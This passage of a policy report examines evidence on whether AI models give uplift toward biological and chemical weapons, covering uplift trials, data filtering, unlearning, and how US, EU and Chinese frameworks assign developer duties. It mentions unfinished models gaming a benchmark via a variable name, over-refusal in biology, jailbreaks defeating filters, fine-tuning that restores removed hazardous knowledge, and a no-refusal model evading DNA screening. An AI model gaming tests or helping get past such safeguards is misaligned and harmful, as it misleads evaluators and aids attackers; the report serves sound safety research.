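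Other testers found more serious weaknesses. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new harmful agent with the model, reviewers rated the plans as only marginally feasible. The model was too optimistic at first and sometimes presented guesses as figures, some of them off by as much as a factor of ten. It readily corrected itself when challenged, so people who knew enough to object got better results. A novice would be more likely to carry the mistake into the next step.

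Anthropic had been more worried about the previous version, Claude Mythos 5. It wrote in that model's June 2026 card that its judgement on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, biologists who had tested both versions rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5, or slightly worse.

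The current version is Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its release on 9 November. It said that the Fable version has strong biology safeguards and that organisations can get access to Mythos if they pass a check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from a larger exercise, in which teams had 16 hours, or about two working days. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found that the model was poor at judging novelty.

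The time saved is an estimate by graders, not a measured difference. Participants' own views are also uncertain evidence. In one scenario, 13 of 16 said they couldn't have done the work in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

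Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but thinks such decisions ultimately depend on overall impressions. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* makes a related criticism of the decision on Mythos 5.1. It calls on Anthropic to expand its tests with people, develop new ones with outside groups and commission independent risk assessments.

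OpenAI relies more on automated tests for its highest threshold, "Critical". In four tests, a model has to predict the outcomes of biological experiments, and three use unpublished data so that the model can't have seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It was fairly close on one (0.53 against 0.60) and well short on another (0.45 against 0.75). OpenAI calls the three new thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts and, in one case, also on a statistical baseline.

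Such tests are closer to biological design than to helping a novice, and they can go wrong in unexpected ways. In a test that OpenAI has retired, models had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that there was only one, but some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test software. The final model scored 0%, below its predecessor's 7.6%.

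SecureBio's outside testing of GPT-6 Astra also gave mixed results. The model could reproduce published biological AI models with 83% of their original performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did no better than Sol on questions about human pathogens. In a test of evading DNA suppliers' security checks, a version without refusals gave the first answer to earn full marks from SecureBio. SecureBio's experts questioned how efficient and reliable the approach would be in practice. Anthropic plans to drop a similar test because it doubts that a good score means the resulting DNA would work.

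Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial could use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, but they could also switch freely between companies' models, so the trial doesn't show what any one company's models contributed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares which details of the testing the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 include or leave out. The three reports were among the most detailed published that spring.

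### Why the results differ

| Study | AI used | Time available | What people produced | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two chatbots | Up to 80 hours each | A team's attack plan | 0.22 points lower out of 9 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | About 3 hours each | Written answers | 0.25 points higher out of 10 for students, 0.88 for experts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Up to 2 days | A plan for acquisition | Anthropic could not rule out serious uplift |
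| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 156 hours each | Laboratory results | 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks; 1.42 times for a typical task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models | Up to 13 hours | Answers to computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |

The type of task probably explains most of the difference between the two 2026 studies. A language model can solve a computer-based problem on its own, so a novice only needs to pass on the answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to follow the model's instructions, notice what went wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice.

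Results also depend on how researchers count success. Hong and colleagues found no gain from AI when they counted only people who finished all three core tasks, but a fairly consistent advantage when they counted intermediate steps. OpenAI also gave partial credit, on a ten-point scale. Partial progress is informative because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, though an attacker would have to finish to have a weapon.

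The effect of people's skill with AI is harder to assess. The successful jailbreaking team in the RAND study and the novices who did worse than their own models both suggest that skill matters a great deal. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used the chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. People who were struggling may have used the chatbots more, which would hide any benefit. Four hours of training may also have been too little to learn to use the models well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, though that may be the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong.

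Nobody can separate the effect of better models from these other differences, because no two of the studies gave similar people the same tasks with older and newer models. GPT-4 in early 2024 and the models in Zhang and colleagues' study differ greatly in ability, but so do the tasks, scoring and time limits. The laboratory trial took so long that two new models came out before it ended. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, its models were no longer the best available.

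Small samples explain some of the apparent disagreement. The RAND and OpenAI studies and the laboratory trial were all too small to detect a moderate gain on their main measures, so their results are compatible with one.

### How little is public about chemical, radiological and nuclear tasks

All the trials so far are about biology. For chemistry, the most specific public evidence is a few expert ratings in the September card for Mythos 5.1. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple search. These ratings are too few and too varied for an average to mean much. The experts may have disagreed because they tried different scenarios or asked for help in different ways.

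The automated tests in the same card are all biological. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life science benchmarks, including one for organic chemistry, but these benchmarks measure general scientific ability. They don't compare the results with what a person could do without the model, and making medicines requires many of the same skills as making poisons.

There is even less evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds don't cover them. An earlier Anthropic system card begins its sections on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on a single page, then has about twelve pages on biology. The evaluation section of the 2025 Claude Opus 4 card has "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" in its heading, but its threat models focus on biology.

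Some of the lack of published evidence has sensible explanations. Much nuclear information is classified, so a company can hardly publish a test based on it, and the company may agree with METR that AI couldn't overcome the difficulty of getting nuclear material. Developers may also have done more testing than they disclose. But the lack of published evidence can't show that the risk is low, and without that evidence outsiders can't check whether the results from biology apply to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They may well not, since making a chemical weapon, for example, doesn't require keeping cells alive.

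### Do chatbots still add little?

NIST's statement that chatbots gave minimal help beyond a search engine fairly described the evidence in July 2024, but it is now out of date for written and computer-based biology. A fourfold gain in accuracy is more than minimal, and even the low end of Zhang and colleagues' range is more than two and a half times the accuracy people achieved with the internet.

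The statement might still be true for practical work by novices, but the evidence is too old and imprecise to rely on. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is a modest gain from mid-2025 models. Those models often failed at analysing genetic sequences, a kind of computer work at which AI has since improved a great deal. The tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 don't include a laboratory trial of novices, so its view that the model may have reached CB-1 rests on the model's scores and on expert opinion.

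It has become hard to argue that models add little for trained scientists. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers is not proof, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate that risk. The estimates of time saved also suggest that models help. Most of this evidence concerns planning and research, though, and the low feasibility scores suggest that even scientists with a good model are far from a workable result when the problem is new.

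The laboratory trial also offers some evidence on whether access to information is one of the main barriers, a question NIST left open. The internet group had the public web, a well-stocked laboratory and eight weeks, but 71 of its 76 members didn't finish the core tasks, so public information was not enough for them. However, many people, with and without AI, got stuck on assembling DNA, where they had to work out which sequences and materials were correct. That is a problem of using information, and a model that solved it reliably could turn access into uplift even without improving anyone's hands-on laboratory skills.

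## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model?

If the danger lies in access to information, the obvious remedy is to remove that information from the model. NIST suggests removing CBRN information from training data "where appropriate", TC260 tells developers to exclude sensitive data, and the EU's Code lists data filtering as an example safeguard. Experiments since 2025 show that developers can make a model much worse in a chosen field with little effect on its other abilities. Making that loss last is harder, and a filtered model can still use a document that someone gives it.

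### Filtering, unlearning and blocking

Filtering takes place before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter for hazardous biology that works in four steps:

1. A language model picks out specialised terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats, to make a blocklist.
2. Software searches every training document for those terms and flags any document with at least two of them, about 8% of the total.
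3. A small classifier, which the researchers trained partly on papers that experts had labelled, scores each flagged document.
4. The developer discards the documents that score above a threshold and trains a new model on the rest.

A stricter version skips the classifier and discards everything on the flagged list. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

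Unlearning starts from a finished model. In one common method, representation misdirection, the developer trains the model further until hazardous text produces random internal signals while ordinary text produces much the same signals as before. A related method, circuit breaking, also scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the hazardous material. All three take far less computing than training a new model.

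Blocking leaves the knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and usually adds filters on questions and answers. This only protects a model that the developer hosts, since anyone with a downloaded copy can remove both the refusal training and the filters. Hosted models are not secure either. Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that people have found easy ways around even the more elaborate filters, and most novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had little trouble with safeguards.

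### How much knowledge filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. They tested the models on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge whose biology questions cover the background to weapons work rather than the work itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The scores below come from EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the study's unfiltered model. Random guessing would score 25% on each test.

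| Test | No filter | Filter with classifier in the last training stage | Stricter filter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

When the answer options were hidden, filtering brought the models down to roughly the level of guessing. In the multiple-choice test, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The stricter filter did slightly worse there, but a 1.4-point gap on 868 questions could easily be chance.

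Anthropic's experiment covered all four kinds of weapon and found a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose and code did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model hardly knew the weapons material to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a leading model.

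The classifier that best spotted harmful documents in a trial run needed too much compute to use on everything, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second check on documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. Unexpectedly, models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data, possibly because the trial documents were written by an AI model and may not have resembled real web pages closely enough.

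Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words) from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only a little of their biology knowledge. They estimated that token filtering left the model only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

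Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but the leading models are much larger, and nobody has published a comparable test on one.

Companies filter their training data but give few details. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data for its 2025 open model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this part of their work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a commercial filter removed or whether it made any difference.

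### How well the removal lasts

Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on material of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. A model with circuit breaking alone returned to its old level after a small part of that training. It also lost its protection when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company adapting such a model could remove the safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text did not affect the filtered models.

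Other tests have also found that models can relearn hazardous knowledge after unlearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) covers several well-known methods, none of which prevented a model from relearning hazardous biology. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard method cut a model's accuracy on hazardous questions to 26%, but brief retraining raised it to 51%, and retraining on 60 examples raised it to 63%. A hardened version of the method held accuracy to 36% in the 60-example test.

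Unlearning can also look successful because it has damaged the whole model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one model lost the hazardous knowledge after gradient ascent, but its accuracy on general questions was 26%, about the same as guessing. Retraining intended to restore the hazardous knowledge partly repaired the model, raising its general accuracy to 55%.

Three studies measured how much text it takes to restore what a model has lost.

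| Study | Field removed | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | More than 305 million | A small fraction of that |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 85 to 92 million | 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 0.1 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |

The second row comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), in which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia. The third comes from *DETER* (2026), in which Glarou and Jaggi used models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The amounts differ so widely partly because the studies define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers, while the other two teams measured how well the model predicted text in the field. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that undid each safeguard fastest,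 as a competent attacker would. By their figures, text about as long as a novel is enough to undo filtering in a small model.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method did better. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly used some of them during training to push the model away from medicine. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, which is still not much text but is about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. The method also did fairly little damage to biology answers, about 0.14 units for each unit of damage to medical answers, compared with 0.35 for filtering alone.

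Filtered biological design tools are easier to restore because the missing data is mostly public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) described the effect of fine-tuning on these tools as an open question. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

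### What filtering cannot reach

The clearest case is retrieval, which version 2.0 of China's Framework names as a source of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models scored little better than guessing without the summary. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, they came close to the unfiltered model when given it. Adding circuit breaking also made the models bad at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied document.

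O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a hazardous paper doesn't need the model to find it, so the uplift may be small. They also designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the summary, so the test shows that the model can understand a text but not that it can teach the material. Turning many papers into advice for a novice is more worrying, and it depends on general ability, which a good filter is meant to preserve.

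General scientific knowledge can also make up for some of what a filter removes. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein model only on non-viral proteins, the model recovered part of its lost ability with viral ones. In its draft guidance for developers, NIST warns of the same effect in chatbots.

Teaching a model falsehoods doesn't solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data, hoping to make hazardous facts harder to relearn. They found no convincing benefit, and the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology often went up. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

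The hardest limit on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is that the same fact can help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword lists nor unlearning can separate them cleanly. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it would discard were hazardous.

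A filter that discards less will miss more hazardous material, and the model will train on what it misses. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. tried to reduce this problem by directing hazardous material into a separate part of the model, which the developer can then delete or switch off. Once that part has begun to specialise, it also tends to absorb related unlabelled material. When Roland et al. left half of the training data unlabelled, ordinary filtering produced a model as good at the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. With separate parts, the figure fell to 60%.

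### Does removal have to be complete?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering is useful even if some attackers can defeat it. Computing is cheap, they say, so an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good material for fine-tuning. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are only a harmless substitute for dangerous material, which would probably be harder to assemble. EleutherAI hopes that filtering will be enough to resist "data-scarce actors", but doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

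Maiwald and colleagues estimate the computing cost of one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. They acknowledge that this figure assumes the attacker already has a suitable set of documents, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. These obstacles matter most for novices. If would-be attackers give up as quickly as Righetti estimates, even a delay of a few weeks could stop many of them.

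It is also somewhat reassuring that an attacker must collect the documents the filter removed before fine-tuning can restore the missing knowledge. Anyone who has those documents already has access to the information, but fine-tuning adds a model that can help them understand it.

The argument is weaker for open models, because only one person has to restore the missing knowledge. Once that person publishes the result, anyone else can download it with almost no effort. For a hosted model, the developer controls the only copy, so filtering the training data is a useful second layer behind refusals and output filters. Someone who got past those would still find a model that knows little about the subject.

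### What legitimate researchers lose

The filtering studies report little damage to general knowledge, but they don't measure damage in the subjects where scientists would be most likely to notice it. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous ones, so the test doesn't cover the overlapping material, which a virologist would want to know about.

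Blocking can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing refusals in biology, reports that some developers block broad categories of biological content as a precaution, which hinders useful science, while others allow more and may let through the most dangerous material.

Rathi and Radford found some evidence that the type of filter affects over-refusal. They trained models to refuse health questions, again as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and to answer everything else. The model with token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

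*Mark, Don't Erase* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model refuses more precisely the more it knows about the hazardous subject. Its method puts a marker in front of hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them, and later trains the model to refuse. The drawback is that the hazardous knowledge stays in the model. The two findings may be compatible. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling its branches apart. A filtered model might therefore manage to refuse all of virology, while a model that has to help with vaccines and refuse weapons questions probably needs to know the difference.

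Developers could also give different users different models. EleutherAI suggests keeping sensitive documents in a restricted database that a filtered model can search only for trusted users, which would turn the weakness with retrieval into an advantage. Roland and colleagues propose building removable modules for virology, nuclear physics and other sensitive subjects into the model itself. A vaccine researcher could use the model with the virology module, while the public version runs without it. In their experiments, this worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each group of users and took a fifth of the computing power. They don't yet know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they accept that some subjects may overlap too much for any method to separate.

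## What does each definition make a developer responsible for?

Suppose two companies each have a chatbot ready for release (both models and all their figures are invented). Model A recites a great deal of published hazardous science, but in a trial on a harmless stand-in task, 11% of novices who used it succeeded, compared with 10% of those who used a search engine. Model B recites little hazardous science because its developer filtered it out of the training data. However, Model B is good at guiding users through tasks, and 25% of novices succeeded with its help, compared with 10% with a search engine.

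An inspector who checked only the models' knowledge would hold back Model A and pass Model B, while one who checked only the trial results would do the reverse. If 1,000 novices attempted the task with each tool, 100 would succeed with a search engine, 110 with Model A and 250 with Model B.

### The two models under the Profile

Whether Model A falls under NIST's definition depends on what "materially" means. If it means "seriously", Model A is a hazard. If it means that the information has to make a real difference to an attacker, one percentage point is probably too little.

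NIST's definition might not cover Model B. The model designs nothing and provides little information that anyone would call nefarious, since explaining why a cell culture died is ordinary laboratory advice. That advice also falls outside another of NIST's twelve risks, which covers recommendations to "conduct illegal activities". But NIST's longer discussion of weapons includes tools that could assist in producing them, so a careful reader would still count Model B.

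The suggested actions on training data and outputs would lead Model A's developer to find the hazardous material, consider deleting it and check how the model handles dangerous questions. Model B would do very well on the same checks. Its developer would discover the problem only if it followed the more general suggestion to evaluate "risk-relevant capabilities" and chose a test in which the model coached somebody. NIST also says that organisations may wish to focus on the most likely and most severe harms. That would favour work on Model B, but only once the developer knew how likely the harm was.

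Each developer fulfils its responsibility by meeting the release thresholds it set for itself. Model B's developer could set a threshold for hazardous knowledge, meet it easily and release the model, having done all that was required.

### The two models under the Code

If both models are advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply, both developers must analyse CBRN risk, whatever their first impressions. It would be hard to argue that Model A significantly lowers the barriers for novices, but its developer still has to consider trained attackers and accidents, which the novice trial didn't cover. Model B makes novices two and a half times as likely to succeed, so it probably meets the barriers clause unless its developer can show that novices still couldn't carry out the rest of an attack.

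The Code nevertheless allows an access test to decide the matter. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, a signatory may add risk estimates to its capability-based tiers for CBRN, but it can't replace the tiers with another criterion, as it could for a risk outside the four specified ones. If both companies set the tier at 70% on a test of hazardous knowledge, Model A reaches it with a score of 85%, while Model B, which scores 30%, doesn't. The AI Office could object, because a signatory has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and Model B's trial undermines that justification.

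If Model B's risk is unacceptable, its developer can't release it until safeguards bring the risk down. More data filtering would probably achieve little. The developer could limit detailed laboratory coaching to vetted users, monitor conversations or keep the weights private. It must also test whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. A safeguard that cuts the success rate to 12% for ordinary users but fails against a well-known jailbreak has not reduced the risk much.

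A signatory's responsibility continues after release. The signatory must describe in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For Model A, one such condition might be a customer connecting it to laboratory robots. The signatory also monitors how people use the model and, with some exceptions, updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. If a model leads to a death, even indirectly, the signatory must normally send an initial report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

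### The two models under version 3.0 of China's Framework

Several of the general risks in version 3.0 concern content. TC260 warns that poor training data can lead a model to output illegal information, and that attackers can get past a model's guardrails to obtain it. Another listed risk is failing to record training data or to make sure it comes from lawful sources. Model A's recitations could count as illegal information if the authorities prohibited the material, however little it helped anyone, but Model B's coaching probably wouldn't count.

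But TC260 also calls for preventing misuse in general, which is broad enough to include coaching. The 2025 entry warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" in China Daily's translation. If version 3.0 keeps the substance of that entry, it could apply to both models, because Model A spreads knowledge and Model B spreads capabilities. Model A's developer could reply that published science was never under control.

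Model B's developer has already excluded sensitive data, the best-known countermeasure from the earlier versions. Its remaining options would be to filter outputs, limit what the service does and trace how people use it. Tracing use is the most relevant to coaching, because a pattern over weeks of conversation may reveal more than any single answer.

The grading system might not distinguish between the two models, because two general assistants with equally many users could get the same grade. If Model A had 15 times as many users, it would probably get a higher grade than Model B. Considering the number of users makes some sense, since Model A would add as many successes as Model B if 15 times as many attackers used it, but the number of users is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

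How much a developer must do depends on the risk grade. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who calls the Framework a benchmark, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that safety requirements should rise and fall with the risk. According to China National Radio, companies are to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems.

The outside parties who verify a company's self-assessment might use a benchmark like the updated one from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the benchmark has a new category for frontier risks, including misuse in dangerous domains. But a benchmark tests the model, not the people using it, so it might not detect Model B's effect on novices.

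In the table, the verdicts for China assume that version 3.0 keeps the substance of the 2025 entry.

| | Profile | Code | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Model A a hazard? | Yes, if "materially" just means "seriously" | Probably not for novices, but the developer must analyse it | Probably, because it spreads knowledge |
| Is Model B a hazard? | Doubtful under the definition, yes under the longer discussion | Probably, under the barriers clause | Probably, because it spreads capabilities |
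| What should the developer test? | Training data, outputs and relevant capabilities | Capabilities or effects in realistic scenarios, and safeguards under attack | Safety at each stage, in proportion to the risk |
| What should it prevent? | Release beyond its own limits | Release while the risk is unacceptable | Illegal outputs and misuse |
| What counts as enough? | Meeting thresholds it chose itself | A justification that it keeps up to date | Measures that match the risk grade |
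| Who can challenge the result? | Nobody under the Profile itself | The AI Office | Outside verifiers and regulators |

### Content or consequences

A developer controls what goes into its model and can examine what comes out. If its duty is about content, it can meet that duty by itself, and the result stays valid until someone changes the model or the list of forbidden material. If its duty is about consequences, whether it meets that duty also depends on events outside its control. Suppose a free model comes out next year and raises the success rate of novices without Model B to 22%. Model B's uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 3, although Model B hasn't changed. Its uplift could also rise if the authorities took down a popular website or a rival withdrew a model.

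A developer responsible for consequences also has to decide who might misuse the model, what they would attempt, what help they already have and how long they would persist. Different assumptions can reverse the conclusion about a model's risk. If Model A's broad knowledge raised the success rate of chemists who were new to biology from 30% to 45%, it would be as worrying in their hands as Model B is in the hands of novices, but a developer that had considered only novices would not discover this.

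Responsibility for content doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to decide which facts are dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objects that general facts about the anthrax bacterium rarely help an attacker, but this is an objection to a badly chosen list. Whoever draws up a better list needs some idea of what attackers lack. Individual developers can then apply the list without thinking about attackers themselves. That is convenient for a small company, but a mistake in the list affects every company that uses it.

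### When nobody knows how much a model helps

If neither company had run a trial, each could still tell whether a duty based on access applied to it, because Model A recites hazardous material and Model B doesn't. A duty based on uplift needs a rule for missing evidence. The choice of rule matters a great deal because it is much harder to show that Model A provides no uplift than to show that Model B does.

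A trial with about 100 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting Model B's effect. To show that Model A is fairly harmless, researchers would have to rule out an uplift large enough to worry about. If they set that threshold at 5 percentage points and the true uplift is 1 point, they need about 730 people per group for an 80% chance of success, using the same non-inferiority method as in the earlier example. That is more than seven times as many people as they need to show that Model B is dangerous.

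A rule requiring developers to prove safety would therefore be hardest on companies like Model A's developer. If developers could instead release any model that nobody had shown to be harmful, Model B would stay on the market until someone other than its developer paid for a trial. The trial would also require access to the model without its safeguards, which outsiders rarely have.

NIST's Profile doesn't assign the burden of proof. The EU guidance puts most of it on the signatory. The signatory's safety margin must also allow for the possibility that people might defeat its safeguards. If a signatory looks for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, it must treat their absence as a further source of uncertainty.

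The Code also helps critics gather evidence. After release, a signatory generally has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. That exception could well apply to a detailed account of how Model B helped people with a dangerous task.

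In China, the burden may also depend on the courts. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. If courts came to treat compliance with the Framework as evidence of proper care, Model B's developer could point to its carefully filtered training data. It might then be in a stronger position than Model A's developer, even though Model B did more to help attackers.

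### When several tools contribute to the harm

A novice might use Model B for coaching and another company's biological design tool for the design. Suppose novices have the following success rates on a task that involves both.

| Help available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search engine only | 10% |
| Design tool | 10% |
| Model B | 25% |
| Model B and the design tool | 40% |

The design tool does not help a novice who has no coach. Together, the two systems add 30 percentage points, but if each were tested alone, Model B would add 15 points and the design tool none, leaving half of the total unexplained. If each company instead measured what its product added when the other was already available, Model B would account for 30 points and the design tool for 15, which add up to 45, more than the total.

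The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging each tool's contribution over every order in which someone could add the tools. Model B adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 22.5. The design tool adds 0 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 7.5, and the two averages add up to 30. None of the three documents suggests dividing responsibility this way, and it would be hard in practice because testers would need a separate group of volunteers for every combination of tools.

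Under the Profile's definition, the design tool is the clearer hazard because it provides "design capabilities". Its developer would bear more responsibility than Model B's developer, even though Model B contributed more. NIST recognises that some risks arise across an ecosystem of systems, but its suggested grouping of the twelve risks puts CBRN under human misuse, not ecosystem risks. NIST also notes that some risks cross these categories.

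Under the Code, a signatory should consider other software into which people might foreseeably integrate its model, and the list of possible sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems. Model B's developer might therefore be responsible for the full 30 points if it could foresee the combination. If the design tool came out after Model B, Model B's developer would have to consider updating its report. The design tool's developer might have no duties under the chapter, which covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code thus makes clear who must act, but it leaves out a company that may be able to act more easily, for example by checking who uses its tool.

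In version 3.0 of China's Framework, TC260 divides responsibility along the chain by giving each group separate guidelines. A company that combined Model B with a design tool and sold the result would have its own duties. If an attacker combined them at home, no company would have those duties. According to Yablonskaya, the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's opinion says that the more autonomous an AI system is, the higher the duty of care of its developers and providers relative to users. Model B's developer would presumably have to take more care if the model ran the design tool by itself as an agent than if it only advised the user.

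### The case for holding developers responsible for access

A duty based on access is easy to check. An outsider can ask a model several hundred questions in an afternoon, and another outsider can repeat the test and get much the same result. This helps a regulator with few staff, such as the AI Office. A developer also can't get a better verdict by choosing a weak trial or a convenient baseline.

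A developer can also run access tests early, by examining its data before it trains the model, when plans are easiest to change. It doesn't have to wait for volunteers to spend eight weeks in a laboratory. Early testing matters when the danger is a pandemic, because waiting to learn from even the first few failures would be too dangerous.

Removing knowledge from a model also works without a correct guess about the attacker, because the knowledge is missing for everyone, whether a novice, a chemist or someone no threat profile included. This is particularly valuable for open models, since people can remove refusals and filters from their own copies. O'Brien and colleagues defend data filtering partly for this reason, though determined people can restore the removed knowledge. Version 3.0 also lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to 华侨网, but a terrorist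 is unlikely to obey it.

The main objection to an access test is that it would lead regulators to wrongly restrict Model A, which adds very little to what attackers can do, and approve Model B. Restricting Model A would take a useful reference away from a vaccine researcher and give the public almost no protection.

Supporters could widen the test to include troubleshooting and practical advice, which would catch Model B. But the test would then measure general laboratory competence, the same quality that makes such a model useful to honest biologists. A developer can delete a list of hazardous passages and still have a good product, but it can hardly do so after removing the model's ability to explain why an experiment failed.

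### The case for holding developers responsible for uplift

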